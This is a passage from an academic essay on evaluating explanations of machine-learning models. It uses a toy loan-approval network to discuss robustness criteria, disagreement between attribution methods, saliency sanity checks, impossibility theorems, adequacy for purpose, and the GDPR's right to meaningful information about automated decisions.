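Schuster and Boge turn Levins's idea into criteria for XAI. *Explanatory robustness* means that different methods agree when applied to the same case. *Method robustness* means that a single method is consistent across relevantly similar applications. Both also require explanations to differ when the cases do.

In their notation, z is a case, meaning an input together with the network's output, and X(z) and X̂(z) are two methods' explanations of z. φ translates one method's explanations into the other's format, d measures the distance between explanations, and d′ the distance between cases. The remaining Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context.

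| Criterion | Requirement | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory robustness | Two methods agree about the same case | d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε |
| | They do not agree across different cases | if d′(z₁, z₂) > γ, then d(X(z₁), φ(X̂(z₂))) > η |
| Method robustness | One method explains similar cases similarly | if d′(z₁, z₂) < α, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ |
| | It explains different cases differently | if d′(z₁, z₂) > β, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > κ |

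Parallel conditions apply to whole networks, so that a method should explain two similarly trained networks similarly and two very different ones differently.

Schuster and Boge want researchers to establish method robustness before comparing methods, because several methods can agree and all be wrong. Two programs that printed "income" for every applicant would agree perfectly, but checking each one separately would show that its answer never changes. Only methods that pass this check should then be compared.

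The check doesn't catch every shared error. The three methods that search for the best single feature would pass it, because they would return a rule about debt if the bank's network decided by debt. Their answers are consistent and agree with each other, but they are wrong about the applicant at (1, 1, 1). Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. They offer their criteria as necessary conditions for trust and leave the question of how often robust explanations are right to future experiments.

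Requiring different cases to have different explanations can be too strict, even as a necessary condition. The network refuses the applicants at (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) for the same reason, a low income, although they differ in two of their three inputs. Schuster and Boge therefore suggest a weaker version, in which different cases should only rarely get similar explanations, but someone still has to decide how rare is acceptable.

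Some popular methods still fail. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of heatmap but not the network's predictions. They also cite an example from Rudin of nearly identical heatmaps for two completely different predictions.

### Shapley values for one approval

We should check that two explanations answer the same question before we count a disagreement against them. SHAP is an example of how easily the questions can differ. It uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the network's output for an applicant and its output for some baseline.

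To calculate the values, we start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's own values one at a time. We credit each feature with the change in output when we switch it, then average each feature's credits over every possible order.

The approved applicant is at (1, 0, 0), and the baseline is (0, 1, 1), which represents someone with a low income, high debt and a flagged postcode. The output is 0 (refuse) at the baseline and 1 (approve) at the applicant, so whatever the order of the switches, exactly one gets the credit.

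| Order of switching | Switch that turns refusal into approval |
|---|---|
| I, D, P | D |
| I, P, D | P |
| D, I, P | I |
| D, P, I | I |
| P, I, D | I |
| P, D, I | I |

Income therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and debt and postcode get 1/6 each. Other baselines give other credits:

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
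| Average over all eight types | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Every row is correct, even though income gets all the credit in one and none in another. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), we ask why the network approved this applicant when it refuses someone with a low income who is otherwise the same. With (1, 1, 1), we ask why it approved her when it refuses another high earner. Schuster and Boge apply explanatory robustness only to methods with the same goal, so these differences are not failures of robustness.

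The credits can still mislead people. The postcode gets zero credit in the second row because the baseline and the applicant have the same postcode, so the calculation never changes it. A reader who sees only the credits will probably conclude that the network ignores postcodes.

Two explanations conflict only if they imply different outputs for the same input. The rows of Shapley values don't imply different outputs, so they don't conflict. The income rule and the debt rule conflict because they make opposite predictions for someone with a high income, high debt and an ordinary postcode.

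### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists mostly compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

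The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is *feature agreement*, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

The two linear fits to the loan network in the first section have a feature agreement of 1/2 when k is 2. The fit around the refused applicant ranks debt and postcode highest, and the fit to all eight inputs ranks income first, with debt and postcode tied for second. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both.

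Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use *gradients*, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each feature. One target network predicted risk scores from seven facts about criminal defendants. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked some defendants' features in partly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

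For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored patches of the image or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, even for logistic regression, a simple model whose weights can be read directly.

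The additive loan score from earlier, 2I − D − P, shows why. For the applicant at (1, 0, 0), the gradients are 2, −1 and −1, because raising her debt would lower her score by a point. Multiplied by her inputs, they become 2, 0 and 0, because her debt is not high and so takes nothing off her score. Both sets of values are correct. The agreement within each pair is also weak evidence, because the paired methods do nearly the same calculation and so are not independent in Levins's sense.

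In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 68 per cent of responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. That figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is in practice, because Krishna and colleagues had picked examples with varying levels of agreement. The way participants chose is more worrying, because they picked SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and in 86 per cent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or had no idea how to decide.

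*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed training networks so that the methods agree on them, with developers controlling the amount of disagreement during training. This agreement is not the evidence Levins had in mind, because the training rewards it whether or not the explanations are right. Training for agreement might make the network simpler and the explanations more accurate, but someone would have to check that separately.

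### Heatmaps that barely change

A method can give consistent results because its output depends little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps for this fault. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, until nothing the networks had learned remained. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change in both experiments.

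Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized, while those from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. In the Integrated Gradients heatmap, people could still make out the bird from the original photograph after several rounds of randomization. But its correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the classification.

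The bird remained visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies its scores by the image. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. Anyone judging by eye could mistake such an outline for an explanation.

Schuster and Boge overstate the failures when they say that most of the heatmaps failed this test. Two methods clearly failed, two passed, and the results for others depended on how the researchers measured similarity. Later work suggests that the clear failures came from modifying the gradients. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. Guided Backpropagation modifies them by discarding negative values.

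Researchers still use the test on new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applied it to heatmaps of 1,000 photographs and found that randomizing more layers significantly lowered the correlation with the original heatmaps. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a program that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckles would also pass.

### What no method can guarantee

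Other results are mathematical and apply to whole classes of methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and linear if the credits for the sum of two models equal the sum of the credits for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

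The problem arises even in a network with one input. Suppose an applicant earns £40,000 and the baseline is £20,000. Network A's score rises steadily from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.6 at her income, and keeps rising. Network B's score rises from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.8 at £30,000, then falls to 0.6 at her income, and keeps falling. Completeness requires the credit for income to be 0.4 in both cases, but a small pay rise would increase her score from network A and reduce her score from network B.

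Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the networks can be flexible enough. For any credit a feature might get, and any way the output might respond to that feature near the applicant, some network has both. Someone who knows only the credit can therefore only guess whether a small increase in the feature will raise or lower the score. The theorem doesn't show how often real networks behave like this. Anyone who can run the network can test the effect of income directly by raising it slightly and checking the score.

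Background knowledge about the network can also make an explanation informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the network could be doing on other inputs. If the network could be any polynomial, knowing its output and gradient for one applicant doesn't rule out any pattern of decisions for other applicants. Those facts become informative if we also know a limit on how sharply the output can change.

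In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for local surrogates. Let G be the family of permitted surrogates and ℓ a measure of error. The distance from the network f to the family is the largest error of the surrogate whose largest error is smallest:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

No matter how accurate a surrogate from G is in one neighbourhood of an input, there is another neighbourhood of the same input where its largest error is at least d(f, G). This is because every surrogate in G has an error of at least d(f, G) at the input where it is least accurate, and we can choose a neighbourhood of the original input that is large enough to include that one.

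In the loan example, let G contain only rules that use a single feature, and count a wrong decision as an error of 1. Every such rule gets some applicant wrong, so the distance is 1. The income rule is right about the applicant at (1, 0, 0) and everyone who differs from her in one feature, but it is wrong about the applicant at (1, 1, 1), so it fails in any neighbourhood that includes that point. If G also includes the rule with the exception, the distance falls to 0 and the theorem no longer implies any error. The theorem therefore shows that people have to choose the neighbourhood that matters to them, not that surrogates are useless.

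More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gave a machine-checked proof that when networks are trained on overlapping features, such as monthly and annual income, no single ranking of all the features can be faithful to every equally good network. These networks may rely on different features, so a faithful ranking must either change from one network to another or leave some features unranked. This matters to a developer who retrains a network every month and wants to publish one list of its important features, but less to an applicant who needs an explanation of the particular network that rejected her application.

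In *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, a 2023 talk sponsored by the Central New York Humanities Corridor, Fleisher argued that treating surrogates as idealized models makes disagreement between methods somewhat less troubling. Idealized models of the same thing often differ but are still useful. The London Underground map and a street map show stations in different places, but passengers use the Underground map to change trains and the street map to walk.

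This is a good reply when methods have different purposes or neighbourhoods, and Fleisher claims only that it partly solves the problem. It doesn't help when two surrogates predict different decisions for the same applicant, because at least one must be wrong, and running the network on that applicant will show which.

### Putting explanations to the test

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that every explanation people draw from an XAI method should yield predictions that could turn out false. They compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" of evolutionary biology, in which someone invents a use for every trait an animal has. With enough ingenuity, one can always find such a story, so finding one proves little.

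A useful test has to separate an explanation from its rivals. When the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen moving about in water, one possible explanation was a vital force in living matter. He then saw lifeless particles move in the same way, which the vital force could not explain. Boge and Mosig express this with a measure of *explanatory power* from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. Leaving out the background evidence, the power of a hypothesis H to explain new evidence E is

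[ P(H | E) − P(H | not E) ] / [ P(H | E) + P(H | not E) ]

The score runs from 1, when hypothesis H explains evidence E perfectly, to −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E. The best evidence for choosing between two hypotheses gives a score close to 1 for one and close to −1 for the other.

Their most successful case comes from drug research. Some compounds act on two biological targets, such as an enzyme and a receptor, and chemists want to know why. In 2021, Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to recognise these compounds and used Shapley values to find the parts of each molecule that mattered most to the prediction. In several compounds, those parts formed a caffeine structure. The data also included a few compounds with caffeine that acted on only one target, and the forests got nearly all of them wrong, as we would expect if the forests were using caffeine as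 a sign that a compound acts on two targets.

Feldmann and colleagues then searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a different group of caffeine derivatives that also acted on two targets. Boge and Mosig conclude that caffeine's role was the only reasonable explanation left. That conclusion seems too strong, because people looking for support in the literature often find it, and other parts of those molecules might also have mattered. Boge and Mosig suggest better tests, such as altering the caffeine structure to see whether the molecules no longer act on both targets.

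### Testing explanations of the network

Boge and Mosig mainly want to use a model to explain the world, whereas Knoks and Raleigh ask about explaining the network. The caffeine case involves both. The 2008 study is evidence about what caffeine does in the body, and the forests' mistakes are evidence about what the forests had learned, so a chemist could be right about one and wrong about the other.

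The logic of testing also applies to networks, where tests are easier to run. Suppose we want to choose between the income rule and the rule with the exception. Running the network on someone with a low income doesn't help, because both rules predict a refusal. At (1, 1, 1), the income rule predicts an approval and the other rule predicts a refusal. The network outputs a refusal, so if these are the only two candidates, that result has an explanatory power of 1 for the rule with the exception and −1 for the income rule.

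Testing a network on inputs where two rival rules disagree is a better use of evidence than computing a fidelity score. If one applicant in a hundred is of type (1, 1, 1), a test on 1,000 random applicants will include only about ten that can distinguish the two rules. One applicant chosen because they are of that type would distinguish them just as well. But we have to think of the rival rule before we know which input to choose, and with a large network the right rival may not occur to anyone.

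Many explanations are too vague to test in this way. The network would still approve the applicant if her debt were high, but we can't infer that from debt's Shapley credit of 1/6, even though the credit is calculated correctly. Heatmaps are even vaguer. To test one, people first have to specify what change to the image should alter the output.

Researchers can also easily pick a test that two competing explanations would both pass. Boge and Mosig describe a network that identified images of tissue containing tumours. Its heatmaps seemed to mark the cancerous regions, though the network might simply have responded to bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to show where the cancer was, and the stained regions matched the heatmaps. But if the cancerous regions were also the bright ones, both explanations predict that match. Changing the brightness of the images and running the network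 again would distinguish the two explanations.

In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues apply the idea directly to a network that predicts how colorectal cancer will progress, treating a published explanation of the network as a conjecture to refute. According to that explanation, the network gives high scores to image patches that show fast-growing tumours, invasion of the surrounding fat, or an aggressive tumour edge. After trying to falsify it, they added a fourth candidate, marked with two question marks: healthy gland tissue, a surprising predictor of a bad outcome.

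### The surrogate as a theory

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues propose treating a surrogate as a scientific theory of the network. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that a theory needs to be *empirically adequate*, that is, to fit what we can observe. In his view, we can accept a theory without believing its claims about what we can't observe, and scientists may choose the most useful of the adequate theories.

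Müller and colleagues require a surrogate to match the network on every input tried so far, predict well on new ones, and come with a procedure for revising it when it makes a mistake. Ordinary surrogates rarely meet the first requirement. Two surrogates that always give the same outputs meet all three equally well, even if they imply incompatible internal mechanisms.

The program CoBoT uses a local method such as LIME to find which features matter most for each input. It then groups the inputs into boxes, such as "length between 0.4 and 0.5 and weight between 1 and 2", with one predicted class per box. If a new input contradicts a box, the program breaks up that box and regroups its contents. For a small network that classified abalone, a kind of shellfish, the best version had only 13 boxes and gave the right answer for 98 per cent of new inputs.

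The results depended heavily on the local method. For a network trained on breast cancer data, CoBoT reached 98 per cent with Integrated Gradients but at most 47 per cent with LIME. In over half of the cases, LIME found no feature that supported the network's output. Müller and colleagues consider the best local method to be whichever works best for the user. That is reasonable when one method plainly fails, but less so when two methods do equally well and give different explanations.

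The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because CoBoT relies on the network's output to classify a new input. It first uses the local method to find which features matter, and the local method needs that output. An applicant with a printed rule would have to predict the decision from the input alone.

The requirement to revise is the most useful part of the proposal. The income rule is empirically adequate until the bank sees an applicant with a high income, high debt and a flagged postcode, and then the bank has to change it. By then, someone has already relied on a wrong explanation, unless the bank tested that combination on the network before anyone applied.

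## Adequacy for a stated purpose

All the criteria so far require choices, such as which inputs to count, how heavily to weigh each error, and which baseline or neighbourhood to use. One philosophical view of scientific models suggests basing these choices on the model's intended use, because no model is good or bad in general, only adequate or inadequate for a particular use. On this view, we can't say whether the rule "approve when income is high" oversimplifies the bank's network until we know what the rule is for.

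### Parker's account

The philosopher Wendy Parker develops this view in detail in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, which is a narrower hypothesis than that the whole model is true. She sees little point in testing the broader hypothesis, because scientists usually know from the start that some of the model's assumptions are false. Scientists often say that a match with observations confirms a model, but she objects that this can lead people to trust results that the test had nothing to do with.

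Climate scientists have done something like this with a recent generation of models. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Parker defines adequacy in two ways:

- A model is adequate in an *instance* of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
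- A model is adequate for a *type* of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. How likely they need to be can depend on what is at stake.

Suppose an applicant at (0, 0, 0) learns the income rule, finds a better-paid job and gets her loan. The rule was adequate in her case. Whether it is adequate for advising refused applicants in general depends on how many of them would follow it and still be refused.

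Parker also argues that a model has to suit its target, user, method of use, circumstances and purpose all at once. Very accurate equations can be inadequate for explaining something if they are too complex for users to find the explanation in them. One of her examples is a 2014 model of the Rhine delta, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the rest of the century. It had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, and fast enough to try many policies within a five-year programme. Haasnoot and colleagues also praised its transparency, because they wanted to explore the options with the people affected. A surrogate's readability is likewise part of what makes it adequate.

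The income rule does well for some purposes and badly for others. The first row of the table applies if 400 of 1,000 applicants have a high income and 10 of those 400 are at (1, 1, 1).

| User and purpose | Result of using the income rule |
|---|---|
| A manager forecasts how many loans the bank will approve | She forecasts 400, and the network approves 390 |
| An engineer predicts the decisions if the network's first unit is stuck at 0 | Every prediction is right |
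| A low-income applicant wants to know what would get her the loan | The advice works for three types and fails at (0, 1, 1) |
| The applicant at (1, 1, 1) wants to know why the bank refused her | The rule says that it should have approved her |
| An auditor checks whether a flagged postcode can cost someone a loan | He finds no sign of it, although it can |

The rule and the network are the same in every row, so these five people could not have determined from a single fidelity score whether to rely on the rule.

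The earlier criteria still matter under this view, because the purpose determines which of them applies. Parker points out that a purpose can include a constraint on how to achieve it, as when a model must predict an event for roughly the right reasons. An engineer who plans to alter a network needs a surrogate that matches the network's mechanism, while an auditor needs one that includes every factor that could change a decision.

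Parker also says that people have to make a vague purpose precise before they can evaluate a model, and that what counts as successfully explaining something depends on one's view of explanation. If the stated purpose is simply to explain the network, the adequacy-for-purpose view does not answer Knoks and Raleigh's question. It helps only with purposes whose success we can recognise without first agreeing on what an explanation is, such as getting a loan or finding discrimination.

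It is unusually easy to test whether a simplified model is adequate for some of these purposes. Scientists can't wait for an accident at a nuclear reactor to learn whether their model predicts the spread of the fallout, so they test it on other materials in other places and have to judge how far the results apply. The bank can test its advice directly. It can run the network on (1, 1, 1) before telling the applicant at (0, 1, 1) to raise her income, and see that the output is still a refusal.

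When nobody can show that a model is adequate for an ambitious purpose, Parker suggests considering a less ambitious one. For example, climate models may not be reliable enough to predict warming within a narrow margin, but they may still show what could happen. Similarly, a developer who can't trust a surrogate's account of a network may still use it to get ideas about what to test.

### What the advice is worth

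Decision theory offers a way to measure how adequate an explanation is for a stated purpose. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) argues that researchers should measure how much explanations improve a specified decision instead of treating them as valuable in themselves. Anyone who proposes a new explanation method would have to state the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility function, which scores each action in each state.

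One of their examples is a refused loan applicant who wants to change the outcome. Her action is to choose a new set of features x′. The state is the gap s between the output she wants and the output the network would give for x′, and her utility is −s². If we code approval as 1 and refusal as 0, an applicant at (0, 0, 0) who raises her income closes the gap and has a utility of 0. An applicant at (0, 1, 1) who does the same still has a gap of 1, so her utility is −1, the same as if she had done nothing.

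But she is worse off than if she had done nothing, because she has spent months finding a better job. We can include that loss by supposing that the loan is worth 10 to each applicant, finding a better-paid job subtracts 4, and paying off a high debt subtracts 3. Without an explanation, she changes nothing and gets 0. The other surrogate in the table is the complete rule, "approve when income is high, unless debt is high and the postcode is flagged".

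| Refused applicant | Follows the income rule | Follows the complete rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 0) | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 − 4 = −4 | 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 |

Let q be the share of low-income applicants who are at (0, 1, 1). The average value of the advice is then

income rule: 6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q
complete rule: 6(1 − q) + 3q = 6 − 3q

If q is 0.1, the income rule is worth 5 on average and the complete rule is worth 5.7. If q is above 0.6, applicants who follow the income rule do worse on average than those who get no explanation. Yet the income rule's fidelity for low-income applicants is 100 per cent whatever q is, because fidelity depends only on the refusals they have already received.

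The average also doesn't show who is worse off. When q is 0.1, the bank could truthfully report that its advice helps applicants on average, even though one in ten of them goes to great trouble for nothing. Adding the exception would help those people, and the others would only have to read a slightly longer sentence.

Hullman and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who knows the input, the network's output and how both relate to the state gains nothing from an explanation computed from that input and output, because she could work out anything useful in it herself. In the loan example, someone who has the table of all eight decisions doesn't need a surrogate. Such explanations can only help people who have mistaken beliefs or who struggle to work out the best action from what they know. Hullman and colleagues therefore want anyone who proposes a method to say how they expect people to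 use it.

They define three measures:

- The *theoretic value* is how much an ideal reasoner's decisions would improve if she knew the features of each case instead of only the overall probabilities.
- The *potential complementary value* is how much those features would add to the judgements that people already make.
- The *behavioural value* is how much real people's decisions improve when they get the explanation.

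They calculate the first two for estimating house prices. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material could reduce the average error by 24.2 percentage points. For a reasoner who already had a person's estimate of the price, the same facts would reduce it by only 9 points. The estimates already contained much of the information, which left less room for an explanation to help.

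These two measures can show in advance that an experiment isn't worth running, but they don't distinguish a good surrogate from a bad one, because both are calculated from the features regardless of what the explanation contains. The income rule and the complete rule would get the same score. Only the behavioural value differs between them, and it can be negative, as it would be for the income rule if q were 0.7 and people followed the advice.

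Hullman and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't suit every decision. For example, past data may be of little help in choosing which unusual start-up to invest in. The value of serving some purposes is also hard to quantify. An applicant may want to know that her postcode counted against her even if she can't move and has no plans to sue.

### What people managed to do

Whether an explanation is adequate for its users is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence is how well people perform with it. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, hold that a method is good if it brings a measurable benefit, which may be completely different for a lay user, an expert radiologist and a developer. Testing an explanation meant for radiologists on inexperienced medical students could therefore give misleading results.

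*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Todd Kulesza and colleagues, 2013) reports an early experiment on how much an explanation can leave out. The researchers gave people explanations of a music recommender that varied in *soundness* (how truthful each part was) and *completeness* (how much of the system they covered), then assessed how well people understood the way it chose songs. Completeness helped more than soundness did, which suggests that designers who cut an explanation down to one or two simple reasons may be removing the more useful quality. The study was small, though, and people who understand a recommender may still not make good decisions with it.

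Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested decisions more directly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Only some participants could see how the model calculated its estimates. Those who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at deciding when to follow them. People who could see how either model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment.

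These models were simple formulas, and participants saw the formulas themselves rather than a surrogate, so a false explanation can't have caused the missed mistakes. An accurate description of a model was adequate for predicting its output but made its errors harder to catch. Parker's account would lead us to expect this result, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a sufficiently faithful surrogate will serve every purpose.

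Later evidence on decisions is also discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled experiments on people working with AI systems and did not find that explanations significantly changed how well the two performed together. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations did not improve people's decisions beyond what the model's prediction alone achieved. They add that some of those experiments may have given people and the model little to gain from working together, in which case even a perfect explanation would have made no difference.

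Most of this research concerns people who use a system's advice to make their own decisions. A refused loan applicant is in a different position, because the system has made the decision and she wants to change or challenge it. Poor results among people using advice show that we shouldn't assume people can act on an explanation just because it is accurate and easy to read, but they don't show that explanations fail for applicants like her.

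### What European law requires

Under European law, the adequacy of some explanations already depends on their purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached her score, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this explanation was wrong. The score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as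 unable to pay 10 euros a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving her the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

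The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a company does not comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail.

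The first requirement excludes explanations that are convenient but untrue, and the second those with too much detail for people to follow. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

The judges did not discuss surrogates, but we can apply their reasoning to the loan network. The income rule would fail the first requirement as an explanation for the applicant at (1, 1, 1), because it contradicts the decision she received. For the applicant at (0, 1, 1), "your income was too low" is true of the decision. But if the bank also had to say how far other data would have changed the result, it would have to add that a higher income alone would have changed nothing. The complete rule satisfies both requirements. For a large network, there may be no short, accurate description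 of the procedure, and the judges did not specify how much a company may then leave out.

The Court also considered who should check the explanation when a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data. The company must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access just because a trade secret is involved. So even when an applicant can't compare a surrogate with the network, somebody independent of the bank might be able to.

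### Who chooses the purpose

The main objection to judging surrogates by their purpose is that whoever chooses the purpose can excuse almost any distortion. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes for explanations, including revealing faulty reasoning and improving the system, but also making people more likely to accept and adopt it. If a bank wants people to accept its system, a false but reassuring explanation may be adequate for that purpose.

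An explanation can serve a purpose that sounds kind to applicants and still hide something from them. Martens and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an explanation they call cherry-picked. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, held her job ten years longer and borrowed 100,000 dollars less, but deliberately doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she had been a man.

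The bank can reply that its explanation is meant to help her get a loan, and that it left out her sex because advice should be practical and she can change her income but not her sex. Judged only by that purpose, the omission is a merit. The same is true in the loan example. "Pay off your debt and we will approve you" is true, short and useful to the applicant at (1, 1, 1), but it hides the fact that she would already have had the loan in a different postcode.

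Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this kind of abuse *explanation hacking*. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), they criticise the trend towards *recourse* explanations, which tell people what they could feasibly do to get a different decision. They think explanations should aim at understanding instead. Purpose is only one of the five parts of Sullivan's own framework, so a surrogate that serves its purpose can still fail on the others.

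Aiming at understanding makes hacking harder because a person who understands a system can answer questions that the bank did not choose. An applicant told only to pay off her debt could not say what would happen if she lived elsewhere. But understanding can't be the only aim, because someone who needs a loan by Friday may reasonably prefer the advice about debt. The bank could give her both that advice and the fact about her postcode.

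Another reply is to make the bank commit to a purpose before it sees which explanation looks best. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a similar abuse, in which people report only the measures by which an algorithm seems fair. It compares this with *p-hacking*, where researchers analyse their data in many ways and publish only the analyses that worked. Scientists guard against p-hacking by registering their plans in advance. If the bank had to register its purpose and its test of success, it could not switch from "showing how we decide" to "giving practical advice" after discovering that postcodes mattered. But it could still register the convenient purpose from the start, so this reply works only if somebody else has a say in the choice.

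That could be the people the decisions affect. The bank's choice of practical advice over disclosure is already a value judgement, and applicants might choose differently. Some scientists may worry that letting applicants choose would bring politics into a technical evaluation. Lusk and Elliott (2022) build on the adequacy-for-purpose view in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*. They hold that scientific assessment arguably has to consider goals beyond knowledge if it is to accommodate non-epistemic values.

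Applicants don't all want the same thing, though, and someone who doesn't know that the network uses postcodes won't ask about them. So the legal approach seems better as a minimum. The GDPR sets a purpose, contesting the decision, that the bank can't replace with a more convenient one, and applicants can also ask for practical advice.

A surrogate built for one purpose may later be used for another. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who produce them are not the people who use them. Similarly, a developer might fit the income rule to help a manager forecast approvals, and the bank's website might later offer it to applicants as advice. The applicant at (0, 1, 1) would then get the wrong explanation, even if nobody had lied. If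 the developer had published the rule with its purpose and the exception, whoever ran the website could have seen that it was not fit for giving advice.

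## What lay people accept or report as an explanation

Applicants might help judge explanations as well as choose what the explanations are for. A bank could show them several surrogates and publish the one that most of them found convincing. Knoks and Raleigh denied that we can learn from lay reports which simplifications are useful. But they did so in a one-sentence aside, where they named Miller as an opponent and gave no argument.

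A *lay report* is what people without technical training say explains a decision, or say is a good explanation of it. Researchers may collect these reports by asking people to rate explanations, for instance from 1 to 7, by studying how people choose and give explanations in daily life, or by asking people for their own accounts of why a system acted as it did. Ratings can differ from people's own accounts. For example, a loan applicant might rate "your income was too low" highly because it is clear and polite, but say that the bank rejected her because it dislikes her neighbourhood.

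### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He also thought that the experts who understand a system best are badly placed to judge whether lay users will find an explanation of it useful.

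Explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls this alternative the *foil*. If we ask why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. The refused applicant at (1, 1, 1) might compare herself with a colleague who got a loan and has the same income and debt but an ordinary postcode. The right answer is then her postcode. If she compares herself with a neighbour who has the same income and less debt, the right answer is her debt.

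People also *select* a few causes from a great many. The psychologist Denis Hilton counted over 20 events and 30 causes in a story of a fatal car accident that was only a few paragraphs long. People tend to pick causes that are unusual, recent or deliberate, or that break a social norm. They explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 by its faulty seals and don't mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch.

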